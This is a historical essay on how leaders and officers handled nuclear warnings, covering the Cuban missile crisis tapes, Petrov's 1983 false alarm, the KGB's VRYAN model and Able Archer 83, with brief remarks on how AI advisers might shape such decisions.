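Waiting became harder to choose as the military built its plans around speed. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. It is attractive because missiles in known silos may not survive for a later decision. A 1968 history of Strategic Air Command suggested that launch on warning was the best military answer to submarine missiles that could destroy American silos, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and official war plans included the option under Carter and Ronald Reagan. General Lee Butler, a former commander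 of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, while the working system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

Blair called this pressure "jamming" the president. In some exercises and high-threat situations, he wrote, the briefing may last only 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to decide. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning and to find more time for the decision, but Blair found in 2018 that exercises still rehearsed rushed decisions.

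Defenders of the system reply that a president can always delay. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that nothing requires a launch when sensors report incoming missiles, and that enough American forces would survive to retaliate later. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of prompt launch think a president and advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. These arguments fairly answer the claim that the system takes the decision away from the president, but they are weaker against Butler's complaint that the choice reaches the president with a deadline, a short list of options, and a recommendation from the officer who commands the weapons.

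Little is known about how a president would behave under that pressure. Blair wrote that even the most serious false alarms of the Cold War never reached a president. But in the decade before 2018, he added, there were more missile launches to track and they were harder to assess, so officers several times alerted a president before they knew whether a launch was a threat.

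## How did Kennedy come to overrule his advisers in the Cuban missile crisis?

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. For nearly two weeks John F. Kennedy and a small group of advisers argued over how to get the missiles out, and Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candour, because only Kennedy and possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general, knew the meetings were being recorded. Since Kennedy knew, the tapes are a better guide to his advisers' thinking than to his own.

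The first plan was to attack Cuba. After the opening meeting on 16 October, the Pentagon began to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, as Naftali and Zelikow recount in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. By the night of 18 October, most of the group leaned towards a naval blockade, which would stop more weapons from reaching Cuba but leave the existing missiles in place. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, calling it a quarantine because international law treats a blockade as an act of war. Six days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

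### The generals' case for an air strike

On the morning of 19 October, Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had just agreed to recommend a massive air strike on Cuban military targets without warning (transcript in Naftali and Zelikow 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy he had no choice but direct military action. LeMay argued that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their mobile missiles in the woods and prepare their aircraft, and that the United States would then drift into war on worse terms. He called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". General Earle Wheeler of the army thought that combining a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest risk for Americans, because only troops on the island could make sure the missiles were gone.

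Kennedy answered that he expected the Soviet Union to retaliate for an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, an American-protected enclave inside communist East Germany. He would then have only nuclear weapons to respond with, which he called "a hell of an alternative", and the European allies would blame the "trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". LeMay replied that the Soviets would do nothing if Kennedy made clear that he would fight for the city, and that weakness over Cuba would invite more pressure on Berlin. Kennedy did not believe that the Soviets could let the Americans kill a lot of Russians without responding, but he agreed with the Chiefs that he had to do something.

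The generals' own doubts helped Kennedy. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, admitted that no one could ever be sure a strike would destroy every missile, and he was reluctant to invade. General David Shoup of the marines asked why missiles in Cuba should justify an attack when the Soviet Union had long aimed a larger force at the United States from its own territory. Kennedy picked up the point, saying that the Cuban missiles added to the danger but did not create it. Shoup was not against using force, however, and after Kennedy left, the tape recorded him complaining to his colleagues that piecemeal action was the real problem.

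Neither side in this argument knew about all the weapons in Cuba. Analysts had seen signs of a storage site for nuclear warheads, but American intelligence never detected the warheads, which were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). They included warheads for tactical weapons, the short-range arms that Soviet troops might have fired at a landing force or at the American base at Guantánamo Bay. When Wheeler called an invasion part of the safest course, he therefore did not know about the weapons most likely to be used against it. LeMay was wrong to think the missiles could be hidden in the woods. The mobile missiles and their equipment were too large, but American officials took several more days to realise this, and until then the mistake made a quick strike seem more urgent than it was.

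The Chiefs could not attack at once, so Kennedy had time to hesitate, whereas a president facing incoming missiles would have only minutes to decide. LeMay said his aircraft could be ready on 21 October at the earliest and that he would prefer the 23rd.

Kennedy also distrusted military promises. Historians often trace this to the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing by CIA-backed Cuban exiles in April 1961, though he did not mention it on 19 October. He instead drew a comparison with 1956, when an Anglo-French attack on Egypt made it easier for the Soviet Union to crush a revolt in Hungary. His latest grievance was from three weeks earlier, when troops were slow to reach a riot at the University of Mississippi. He had grumbled on tape about the army's talk of "split-second timing", which in his experience "never works out".

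Kennedy still did not overrule the Chiefs that morning. Naftali and Zelikow think he left the meeting less sure about the blockade. Bundy, his national security adviser, had switched overnight from favoring no action to favoring a surprise air strike. By his own later account, Kennedy asked him to keep that option open. Kennedy then left on a campaign trip and told Robert to "pull the group together".

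The group spent the day at the State Department, split into two camps. Bundy, Taylor, CIA director John McCone, Treasury secretary Douglas Dillon and former secretary of state Dean Acheson wanted to bomb Cuba. Defense secretary Robert McNamara disagreed. Robert Kennedy said that a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor was "not in our traditions" and wanted action that gave the Soviets a chance to pull back. Secretary of state Dean Rusk then had the two sides form working groups and refine their plans.

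When Kennedy met the National Security Council on 20 October, he could therefore compare two worked-out proposals. According to *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026), one adviser, apparently McNamara, called an ultimatum backed by air attack too risky and said that the United States might have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy chose the quarantine, taking the advice of McNamara and his own brother over that of the Joint Chiefs and Bundy.

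### The retaliation that Kennedy put off

On 23 October Kennedy approved a plan for what to do if a U-2 was lost over Cuba. If hostile fire had clearly caused the loss, his commanders would recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely responsible. Minutes held by the JFK Library show that Kennedy kept the decision for himself but let McNamara make it if Kennedy was unavailable, a small case of predelegation. The State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* records Taylor's report that eight aircraft stood ready to destroy a site within two hours.

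Four days later, on the afternoon of 27 October, the advisers learned that a Soviet missile had brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains an abridged transcript of the discussion. McNamara wanted to destroy the missile site at dawn. Somebody pointed out that a Cuban gun crew might fire through indiscipline, but a Russian crew firing a missile was no accident. Kennedy went along at first, suggesting that they say nothing in advance and "just take the reprisal".

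Over the evening Kennedy moved away from this. Destroying one site would leave the next U-2 exposed to the others, and he wanted to know whether Havana had confirmed the shootdown. At the nine o'clock meeting he said he saw no use in a half-measure and asked to "keep tomorrow clean". Bundy's official minute, the *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, records that the response would wait until after the next day's flights and the replies from Khrushchev and U Thant, the head of the United Nations.

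Kennedy had only postponed retaliation, though writers often describe his decision as a refusal to retaliate. He told the same meeting that if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes again, he would bomb all the anti-aircraft missile sites, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*. He also called up 24 squadrons of air reserves, which an invasion would need. Blight got the impression from the transcript that Kennedy had privately decided not to go to war whatever happened. That may be right, but Khrushchev gave way the next morning, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to attack.

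The Joint Chiefs had recommended the full air attack by 29 October, followed by an invasion, unless they had firm proof that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. But when Taylor asked them that evening about hitting a single anti-aircraft site, LeMay opposed it, saying there was "little to gain and a lot to lose" (State Department, *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*). Wheeler feared that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles at the United States. In holding off on a reprisal, Kennedy did what LeMay, the most aggressive of his generals, advised, although LeMay still wanted the far larger attack.

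Neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that Soviet air defence officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow. History News Network's *October 27, 1962* reports that Khrushchev was furious and ordered "No independent initiatives." The advisers had reasonably inferred from the Russian crew that the Kremlin had decided to fire, but they were wrong. A reprisal at dawn would have answered an escalation that Khrushchev had not ordered. By delaying, Kennedy avoided that mistake without having to guess correctly who had given the order.

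Kennedy could delay the strike because the plan of 23 October called for a recommendation to the president rather than an automatic strike, and because, by the time the group discussed the shootdown, McNamara thought it was too late to strike that day.

### The missiles in Turkey

On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a private letter that most of Kennedy's advisers read as an offer to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States also withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey.

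Kennedy thought the new terms would look reasonable to most of the world. The Jupiters had little military value, and his government had tried to remove them the year before. He worried about explaining a war over Cuba that he could have avoided by giving up the missiles. He had already suggested on 21 October that the United States might eventually support a UN resolution withdrawing missiles from Cuba, Turkey and Italy, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

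Nearly everyone who spoke in front of Kennedy opposed the trade. Bundy warned that the allies would think Washington was selling them out for its own safety, a view he called irrational and crazy but "a terribly powerful fact". Rusk wanted to keep Cuba separate from the arms balance in Europe. That evening Taylor told the other Chiefs that Kennedy seemed to be the only one in favour.

Kennedy also discovered that his staff had not prepared the missile trade. He had been talking about it for a week, but when he asked what negotiations they had held with the Turks, he learned that there had been none. Rusk had asked two ambassadors for their opinion, and George Ball, Rusk's deputy, explained that approaching the Turkish government would have been "extremely unsettling". Bundy said, "We decided not to." The advisers had not done the work that would have made the trade easy to choose because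 they thought it was a bad idea, though they had not deceived Kennedy or disobeyed an order.

The opposition was weaker than it sounded. While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara set out step by step where an attack would lead:

1. Cuban and Soviet forces would keep shooting at American planes, so the United States would soon have to attack Cuba.
2. The attack would have to be massive, and would almost certainly lead to an invasion.
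3. The Soviet Union would probably respond by attacking the Jupiters in Turkey.
4. NATO would have to strike back at Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea.

McNamara proposed disabling the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba, so that the Soviets would have less reason to hit Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why, in that case, they should not simply trade them. Ball now said he would accept Khrushchev's offer, and that if the deal could wreck NATO, NATO "isn't that good to us". McCone favored trading the Jupiters at once while threatening to bomb if the Soviets fired on another plane.

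When Kennedy came back, Bundy told him that opinion was substantially divided and asked Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser on Soviet affairs, to explain. Thompson described a choice between preparing to attack and steering Khrushchev back to his first offer, and called the Turkish proposal "clearly unacceptable". Ball and McCone, two senior advisers who had just argued for the trade, were away drafting, and in the published excerpts nobody told Kennedy that they had supported it. Kennedy raised the trade again himself, saying that they could not very well invade Cuba when they could have removed the missiles by making a deal.

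But Thompson did improve the decision. Kennedy believed that Khrushchev could not drop a demand he had made in public. Thompson thought Khrushchev most needed to be able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion". Kennedy doubted this but agreed to answer Khrushchev's first letter and leave Turkey out of the reply. On 28 October Khrushchev publicly accepted those terms.

Khrushchev had another reason to accept. At about 7:45 the evening before, Robert Kennedy had met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, sent that night, Kennedy warned that the crisis was getting worse and that the military wanted the president to "respond to fire with fire". He also discussed the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Blight, writing in 1987, described a hint that the missiles would probably be removed in due course, and thought the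 warning mattered more. History News Network describes a secret deal, which the public did not learn about for 25 years. Because the letter and the private assurance reached Moscow together, nobody can tell whether Thompson's approach would have worked by itself.

Blight thinks probably only five of the advisers at the late meeting, apart from the two Kennedys, knew about the visit to Dobrynin. The private channel let Kennedy offer the trade without first persuading the committee. He sent the offer through his brother Robert, who had argued against the trade.

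### Officers beyond either leader's reach

Other units besides the crew that shot down Anderson were outside their leaders' control that day. An American U-2 from Alaska strayed over the Soviet Union, and that evening a Soviet submarine captain in the Atlantic may have come close to using a nuclear weapon.

His submarine, B-59, was one of four that had left northern Russia on 1 October, each with a single nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted them and dropped small practice charges to signal them to surface. Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure, but the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes, as Burr and Blanton (2002) explain in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Inside the submarines the temperature reached 50°C and sailors fainted. The crews had unreliable contact with Moscow and followed the crisis on American public radio.

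The submarine B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries were exhausted. Aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still at the top and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

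In the popular version, Arkhipov cast a deciding vote. According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the captain and the political officer had agreed to fire, and their approval would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov happened to be aboard and was entitled to a say. By some accounts he argued with Savitsky at length.

Arkhipov himself told neither story. In a 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said the searchlights had blinded the commander, who physically could not give an order. Once the commander could see again, "it became clear" that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that a commander might instinctively have dived after the first burst, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own role.

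All the accounts have weaknesses. Ketov was not aboard B-59, and the crew members who support the story of the order were not on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but he wanted to defend the navy's reputation and regarded the first newspaper report of the incident as part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention the order. The National Security Archive, which has collected these accounts for two decades, concludes that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped to stop him. The evidence for a formal vote is much weaker. If Ketov is right, a calm officer and a crowded stairway both helped to prevent the torpedo's use, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had any influence over events on the tower.

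### Did Kennedy ignore the experts?

People often cite the crisis as an example of a wise leader who knew better than his advisers. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* applies the example to AI. By its account, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, only the president disagreed, and an AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might also have favoured bombing.

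The tapes support only part of this. Advisers argued for the blockade from the first week, and for a time most of the group preferred it. Kennedy had less support over the Jupiter missiles, but even then he adopted Thompson's letter as well as his own trade. Some of his military advisers' worst predictions were wrong, including LeMay's that a blockade would lead straight to war. Their prediction that the Soviet Union would not retaliate for an air strike was never tested. The claim about AI is guesswork, and by the commentary's own account, a very good system might have recommended restraint.

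The psychologist Irving Janis instead concluded that Kennedy did better in 1962 than at the Bay of Pigs because he had changed how his advisers argued. In the 1970s Janis popularised the term groupthink for the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement above a realistic look at the alternatives. He used the Bay of Pigs as an example and the missile crisis as a counterexample, although many of the same men had advised Kennedy both times. The rival working groups of 19 October fit his theory well, as does Kennedy's absence on 27 October, when advisers who had sounded united began to disagree. But Janis classified the two cases after he knew how they had ended, and two decisions by one president cannot show that organised disagreement caused the better outcome.

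The disagreement also had drawbacks. On 19 October it weakened the near-consensus for a blockade and revived the option of a surprise air strike. On 27 October McNamara and Ball left the room to draft rival letters, a sensible way to compare two policies, so they were absent when Thompson summarized the debate for the president.

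## What did Soviet reliance on computer warnings lead to in 1983?

In 1962 Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles from photographs and from advisers who argued over them in front of him. By 1983 the Soviet Union was using computers for part of that work. A computer at a satellite command centre sorted flashes over the United States into missile launches and false signals. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had another that calculated how far Soviet power had fallen behind American power. An officer rejected a false satellite alarm within minutes. The KGB's score was much harder to reject, because it matched what Soviet leaders already feared and no single event could prove it wrong.

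### Five missiles at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off at Serpukhov-15, the secret command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he remembered that his team was close to panic. The siren soon sounded again, and before long the system was reporting five missiles on their way from the United States. The false alarm came at a tense time, as Soviet forces had just shot down an airliner bound for South Korea, which they suspected of spying.

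The satellite system had formally entered service only the previous December, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). A computer processed the data and produced the assessment, though the crew could also look at the picture from the sensors. According to Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the designers were particularly proud of leaving the assessment to computers instead of people. All That's Interesting's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who ‘Saved The World’* quotes Petrov as saying the satellites reported the missiles that night "with the highest degree of certainty".

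The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also looked for the launches in the satellite picture but could not see them. Petrov then told the command centre above his own that the alarm was false, although he later put his confidence at "only 50/50".

Over the years, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack, so a handful of missiles seemed strange, and he did not completely trust such a new system, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017). Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives the small number of missiles as his main reason. He also knew that false alarms happened and thought a sudden attack unlikely, even in that tense autumn.

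Petrov's other reason was that Soviet ground radar, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it might seem. Soviet warning radars gave about 13 minutes' notice of an American land-based missile, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review of the period by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The flight takes about half an hour, so for roughly the first quarter of an hour the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles were real.

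The satellite picture was better evidence than the computer warning because, although it came from the same satellites, it did not depend on the software. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light, and the usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like a launch. American officers had similarly checked the sensor data in November 1979 and found that an attack display was false.

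Petrov's idea of how a war would start was independent of the whole warning system, but he was lucky that it helped him recognize the false alarm. If the same fault had made the system report two hundred missiles instead of five, his training would have given him reason to believe the warning.

### What Petrov was allowed to decide

In the popular story, Petrov chose not to pass the alarm on. Podvig thinks that the system had already sent it up the whole chain of command automatically. Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report his assessment, and several steps lay between his report and a launch:

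1. The command post of the early-warning army added its own assessment.
2. The main command centre of the Air Defence Forces received the warning next.
3. The General Staff, which ran the armed forces, validated it and called the political and military leaders.
4. The leaders could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order. In peacetime the missile forces could not have carried one out.
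5. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

Podvig therefore thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Even if everyone had believed the satellites, he argues, the most drastic decision that night would have been to issue the preliminary command. Chatham House also suggests that Petrov may have prevented that command. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise, because he could not have known what his superiors would do with a confirmed alarm.

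This argument depends on how the Soviet Union planned to respond to an attack. Podvig writes that the country had rejected launch on warning. Its leaders expected enough missiles to survive a first strike, and its radars would have detected an attack too late for them to think. American analysts were less sure. The National Security Archive has published a CIA report that describes a strong Soviet bias towards striking first, and reads it as evidence of a launch-on-warning doctrine. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that the general secretary, the Soviet leader, could order a launch alone if time was very short, but Podvig is almost certain that he could not. Podvig draws on Russian histories and interviews with Soviet insiders, so he is probably right about the procedure, but nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed it.

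Earlier mistakes support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, while showing the system to a senior party official. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, which officers cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

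Podvig attributes these refusals partly to the equipment's poor reputation, since officers who knew it often failed were ready to disbelieve it. If the satellites had been more reliable, Petrov would have seen fewer false alarms but had less reason to doubt the ones he saw. An official whose AI adviser has been right for years would likewise have less reason to doubt it when it is wrong.

Petrov got little thanks. His commanding officer did not support him at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times, although doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* reports that his superiors first praised him but also questioned him intensely. The army probably gave him no reward because one would have drawn attention to the satellites' failure. The defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. The public learned of the incident only after the Soviet Union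 collapsed, when the general who had commanded Petrov spoke about it.

### The KGB's score for Soviet power

VRYAN was a computer model that the KGB developed in the mid-1970s and began using in 1979. The name abbreviates the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what is public about it comes from a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the US president on intelligence. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The review became public only in 2015, after a 12-year campaign by the National Security Archive (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015, *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*). Censors have cut many passages, often including the source of a claim.

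The model's main purpose was to identify moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike first. In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the balance between the two countries had become too complicated to assess without a computer, and the Politburo approved using one.

VRYAN's database held 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know the individual elements, but its sources said they came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The software combined all this into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The Politburo reportedly received the results once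 a month.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

Some KGB officers had at first hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but by 1984 it was only five points above the danger line.

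It is not clear what the leaders would have done if the score had fallen below 40. The Board's report includes a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked within a few weeks, but the passage just before it is censored, so readers cannot tell who made the claim or how reliable that person was. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no link to military operations. The Board also could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo's thinking.

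The computer's score may have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. American analysts ran similar simulations and estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its wartime objectives. But a country's weakness does not show that anyone plans to attack it. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Recalculating the balance did not test that assumption, so even an accurate score could have made Soviet leaders fear an attack without good reason.

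The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They may have found a number that seemed scientific more persuasive than an analyst's opinion. The number was also harder to dispute, because a sceptic would have had to know which of the 40,000 elements had changed and why.

### Blood donors and slaughterhouses

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American government was preparing for war and might strike first. He made watching for signs of a nuclear attack their top priority. Historians usually call this effort Operation RYaN, but the Board used the name VRYAN for both the operation and the computer model. Andropov wanted the first instructions ready by November. The staff asked for more time but did not get it, and some officers abroad thought the hurry had produced badly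 designed questions.

Many of the questions were sensible, such as those about NATO's war plans and the aircraft from which an American president would command a war. Others were very strange. Moscow wanted officers to monitor the movement of money and gold on Wall Street, and of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. It later told the KGB's London office to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Moscow seems to have thought that many small changes would reveal a government's preparations for nuclear war.

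The Board described how the operation became self-reinforcing. None of the London officers who handled political reporting for RYaN believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But Moscow kept asking, so the office sent whatever fitted the list. One officer reported a local appeal for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and headquarters singled out the report as especially interesting.

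In March 1984 the KGB's London office sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. It sent the story as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after hearing a BBC report. KGB reports from abroad normally did not name their sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell when an alarming cable was repeating public news.

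From February 1983, Moscow required its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. This rule might have broken the cycle, because a steady run of empty reports from many capitals would have been good evidence that nobody was preparing an attack. But the London office often missed the deadline, and Moscow had to send it reminders while praising the blood-donor report.

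Petrov told his superiors that the computer was wrong, whereas the London officers kept sending headquarters the material it wanted even though they thought headquarters was wrong. Petrov had to make one judgement in a few minutes, and his superiors could soon see whether missiles had landed. The London officers faced a prediction with no date, so an uneventful week did not disprove it, and each trivial report seemed harmless on its own. A staff that gave an AI adviser a long list of warning signs and asked for every match could create the same problem, because some records in a large collection will match by chance.

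It is uncertain whether these reports, such as those about blood donors, affected the 45-point score. The Board did write that even innocuous items entered the database, and Jones and colleagues count agents' reports among the 40,000 factors. American analysts thought in 1988 that the model's results might have made KGB headquarters more anxious.

Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, doubts that the computer mattered at all that year. That autumn, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the research arm was still working on RYaN and that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". In 1986, Warsaw Pact intelligence officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

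This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979. Kryuchkov may have meant a newer system for sorting agents' reports, separate from the model that scored the balance of power. If there was only one system, the Board's sources probably exaggerated how well it worked. The stories about the London office do not depend on whichever explanation is right, because a card index could have contributed to the same fear.

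### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Board dated the 1983 exercise to 7–11 November, while a British summary gave 2–11 November. In Miles's account of the script, a war that began in Yemen spread until Soviet troops crossed into West Germany under cover of chemical weapons. NATO could not stop them with conventional forces and turned to nuclear strikes.

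Soviet intelligence watched the exercise every year, but this time NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, the highest level, but now messages raised them to it in stages from normal readiness. The Board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. These changes mattered because Soviet war planners had long assumed that a NATO attack might begin under cover of an exercise.

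The Soviet response was larger than in previous years. According to the Board, it included the following measures:

- The KGB told its offices in Western Europe to report any increase in the alert status of American bases.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, including some over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas.
- Soviet air forces suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
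- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- Some units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock and received priority targets.

By 11 November the Soviet Union had apparently ended the alert. That day the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares".

### General Perroots leaves the alert level alone

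Leonard Perroots was the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe. During the exercise, his analysts noticed that Soviet air units in East Germany had raised their readiness. Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether American forces should raise their real alert level too. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was not enough evidence to justify a higher alert.

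He had incomplete information. The flight ban overlapped with the holiday for the Russian Revolution, so the lack of flights did not look suspicious. The ban had lasted nearly a week before anyone noticed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the alert until about two weeks after the exercise. One intercepted order covered a Soviet air army in Poland and, according to the memo Perroots wrote in January 1989, "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

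Perroots asked in the memo what might have happened if American forces had begun a precautionary alert. He was no longer certain what he would have advised if he had known everything in time. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and noted that officers like him had received no guidance on what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean. According to the CIA staff who replied to the memo, Perroots worried that another officer in his place, even with better intelligence, might recommend a precautionary alert that would make matters worse.

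Moscow had just asked its spies to look for a higher American alert level. If Perroots had recommended raising the level as a precaution, the spies would have had a real increase to report. A faster and more complete American warning system might therefore have made the week more dangerous, unless it had also shown why the Soviets were taking their measures.

The State Department published a transcript of the memo in 2021 in its official series of diplomatic documents. In November 2025 the National Security Archive reported in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* that the department had quietly removed the transcript, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix. The Archive had sued for a copy of the original memo, and the department said it removed the pages because the courts had let the CIA withhold the original. According to the Washington Post, this was the first known case of the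 department removing published documents from the series. The Archive has put the pages back online.

### Was the war scare real?

American intelligence agencies first examined the question in a formal estimate in May 1984, six months after the exercise. They concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was mainly propaganda against new American missiles in Europe. The analysts argued that a country expecting a nuclear attack would prepare all its forces, but the Soviet Union had alerted only selected air units. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said that analysts could confidently distinguish real preparations from the Warsaw Pact "rattling their pots and pans".

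The Board found two weaknesses in this argument. Analysts had assumed that any unit they had no information about had not raised its readiness. A limited alert was also ambiguous. Some intelligence officials told the Board that Soviet commanders might have wanted to be ready for an attack without provoking one. If so, a frightened leadership would have kept its preparations small and secret.

The Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviet side, though it found the depth of the worry hard to judge. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". It criticized the agencies most sharply for giving the president one confident answer when they knew very little about how Soviet leaders made decisions. The Board wanted estimates to set out each plausible explanation and weigh both how likely it was and how dangerous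 it would be to reject it if it was true.

Suppose analysts in 1984 had seen only one chance in five that Soviet fear was real, but thought that wrongly dismissing real fear would be ten times as harmful as wrongly dismissing propaganda. Multiplying each explanation's probability by the relative harm of wrongly dismissing it gives 2 for real fear and 0.8 for propaganda. Real fear, though less likely, would then have deserved more of the president's attention. A summary by a person or an AI system that gave only the most likely explanation would have omitted it.

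Miles thinks the Board was wrong about how afraid the Soviets were. He finds very little alarm in records from the Soviet side of Europe. East Germany's defence minister told his party leader that the exercise would unfold as in previous years. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave it barely more than a page. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack, and one asked his interviewer why this exercise was so interesting. Miles argues that Soviet leaders stirred up fear of war to build opposition to the American missiles.

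His best evidence is testimony that Soviet officers monitored the network NATO would use to release nuclear weapons. General Geli Batenin of the General Staff recalled that they listened to a test signal on it every hour and believed they would recognise a real order. Kryuchkov confirmed that they had this access. If so, they would have known that the exercise was only an exercise without relying on VRYAN or on nervous reports from London.

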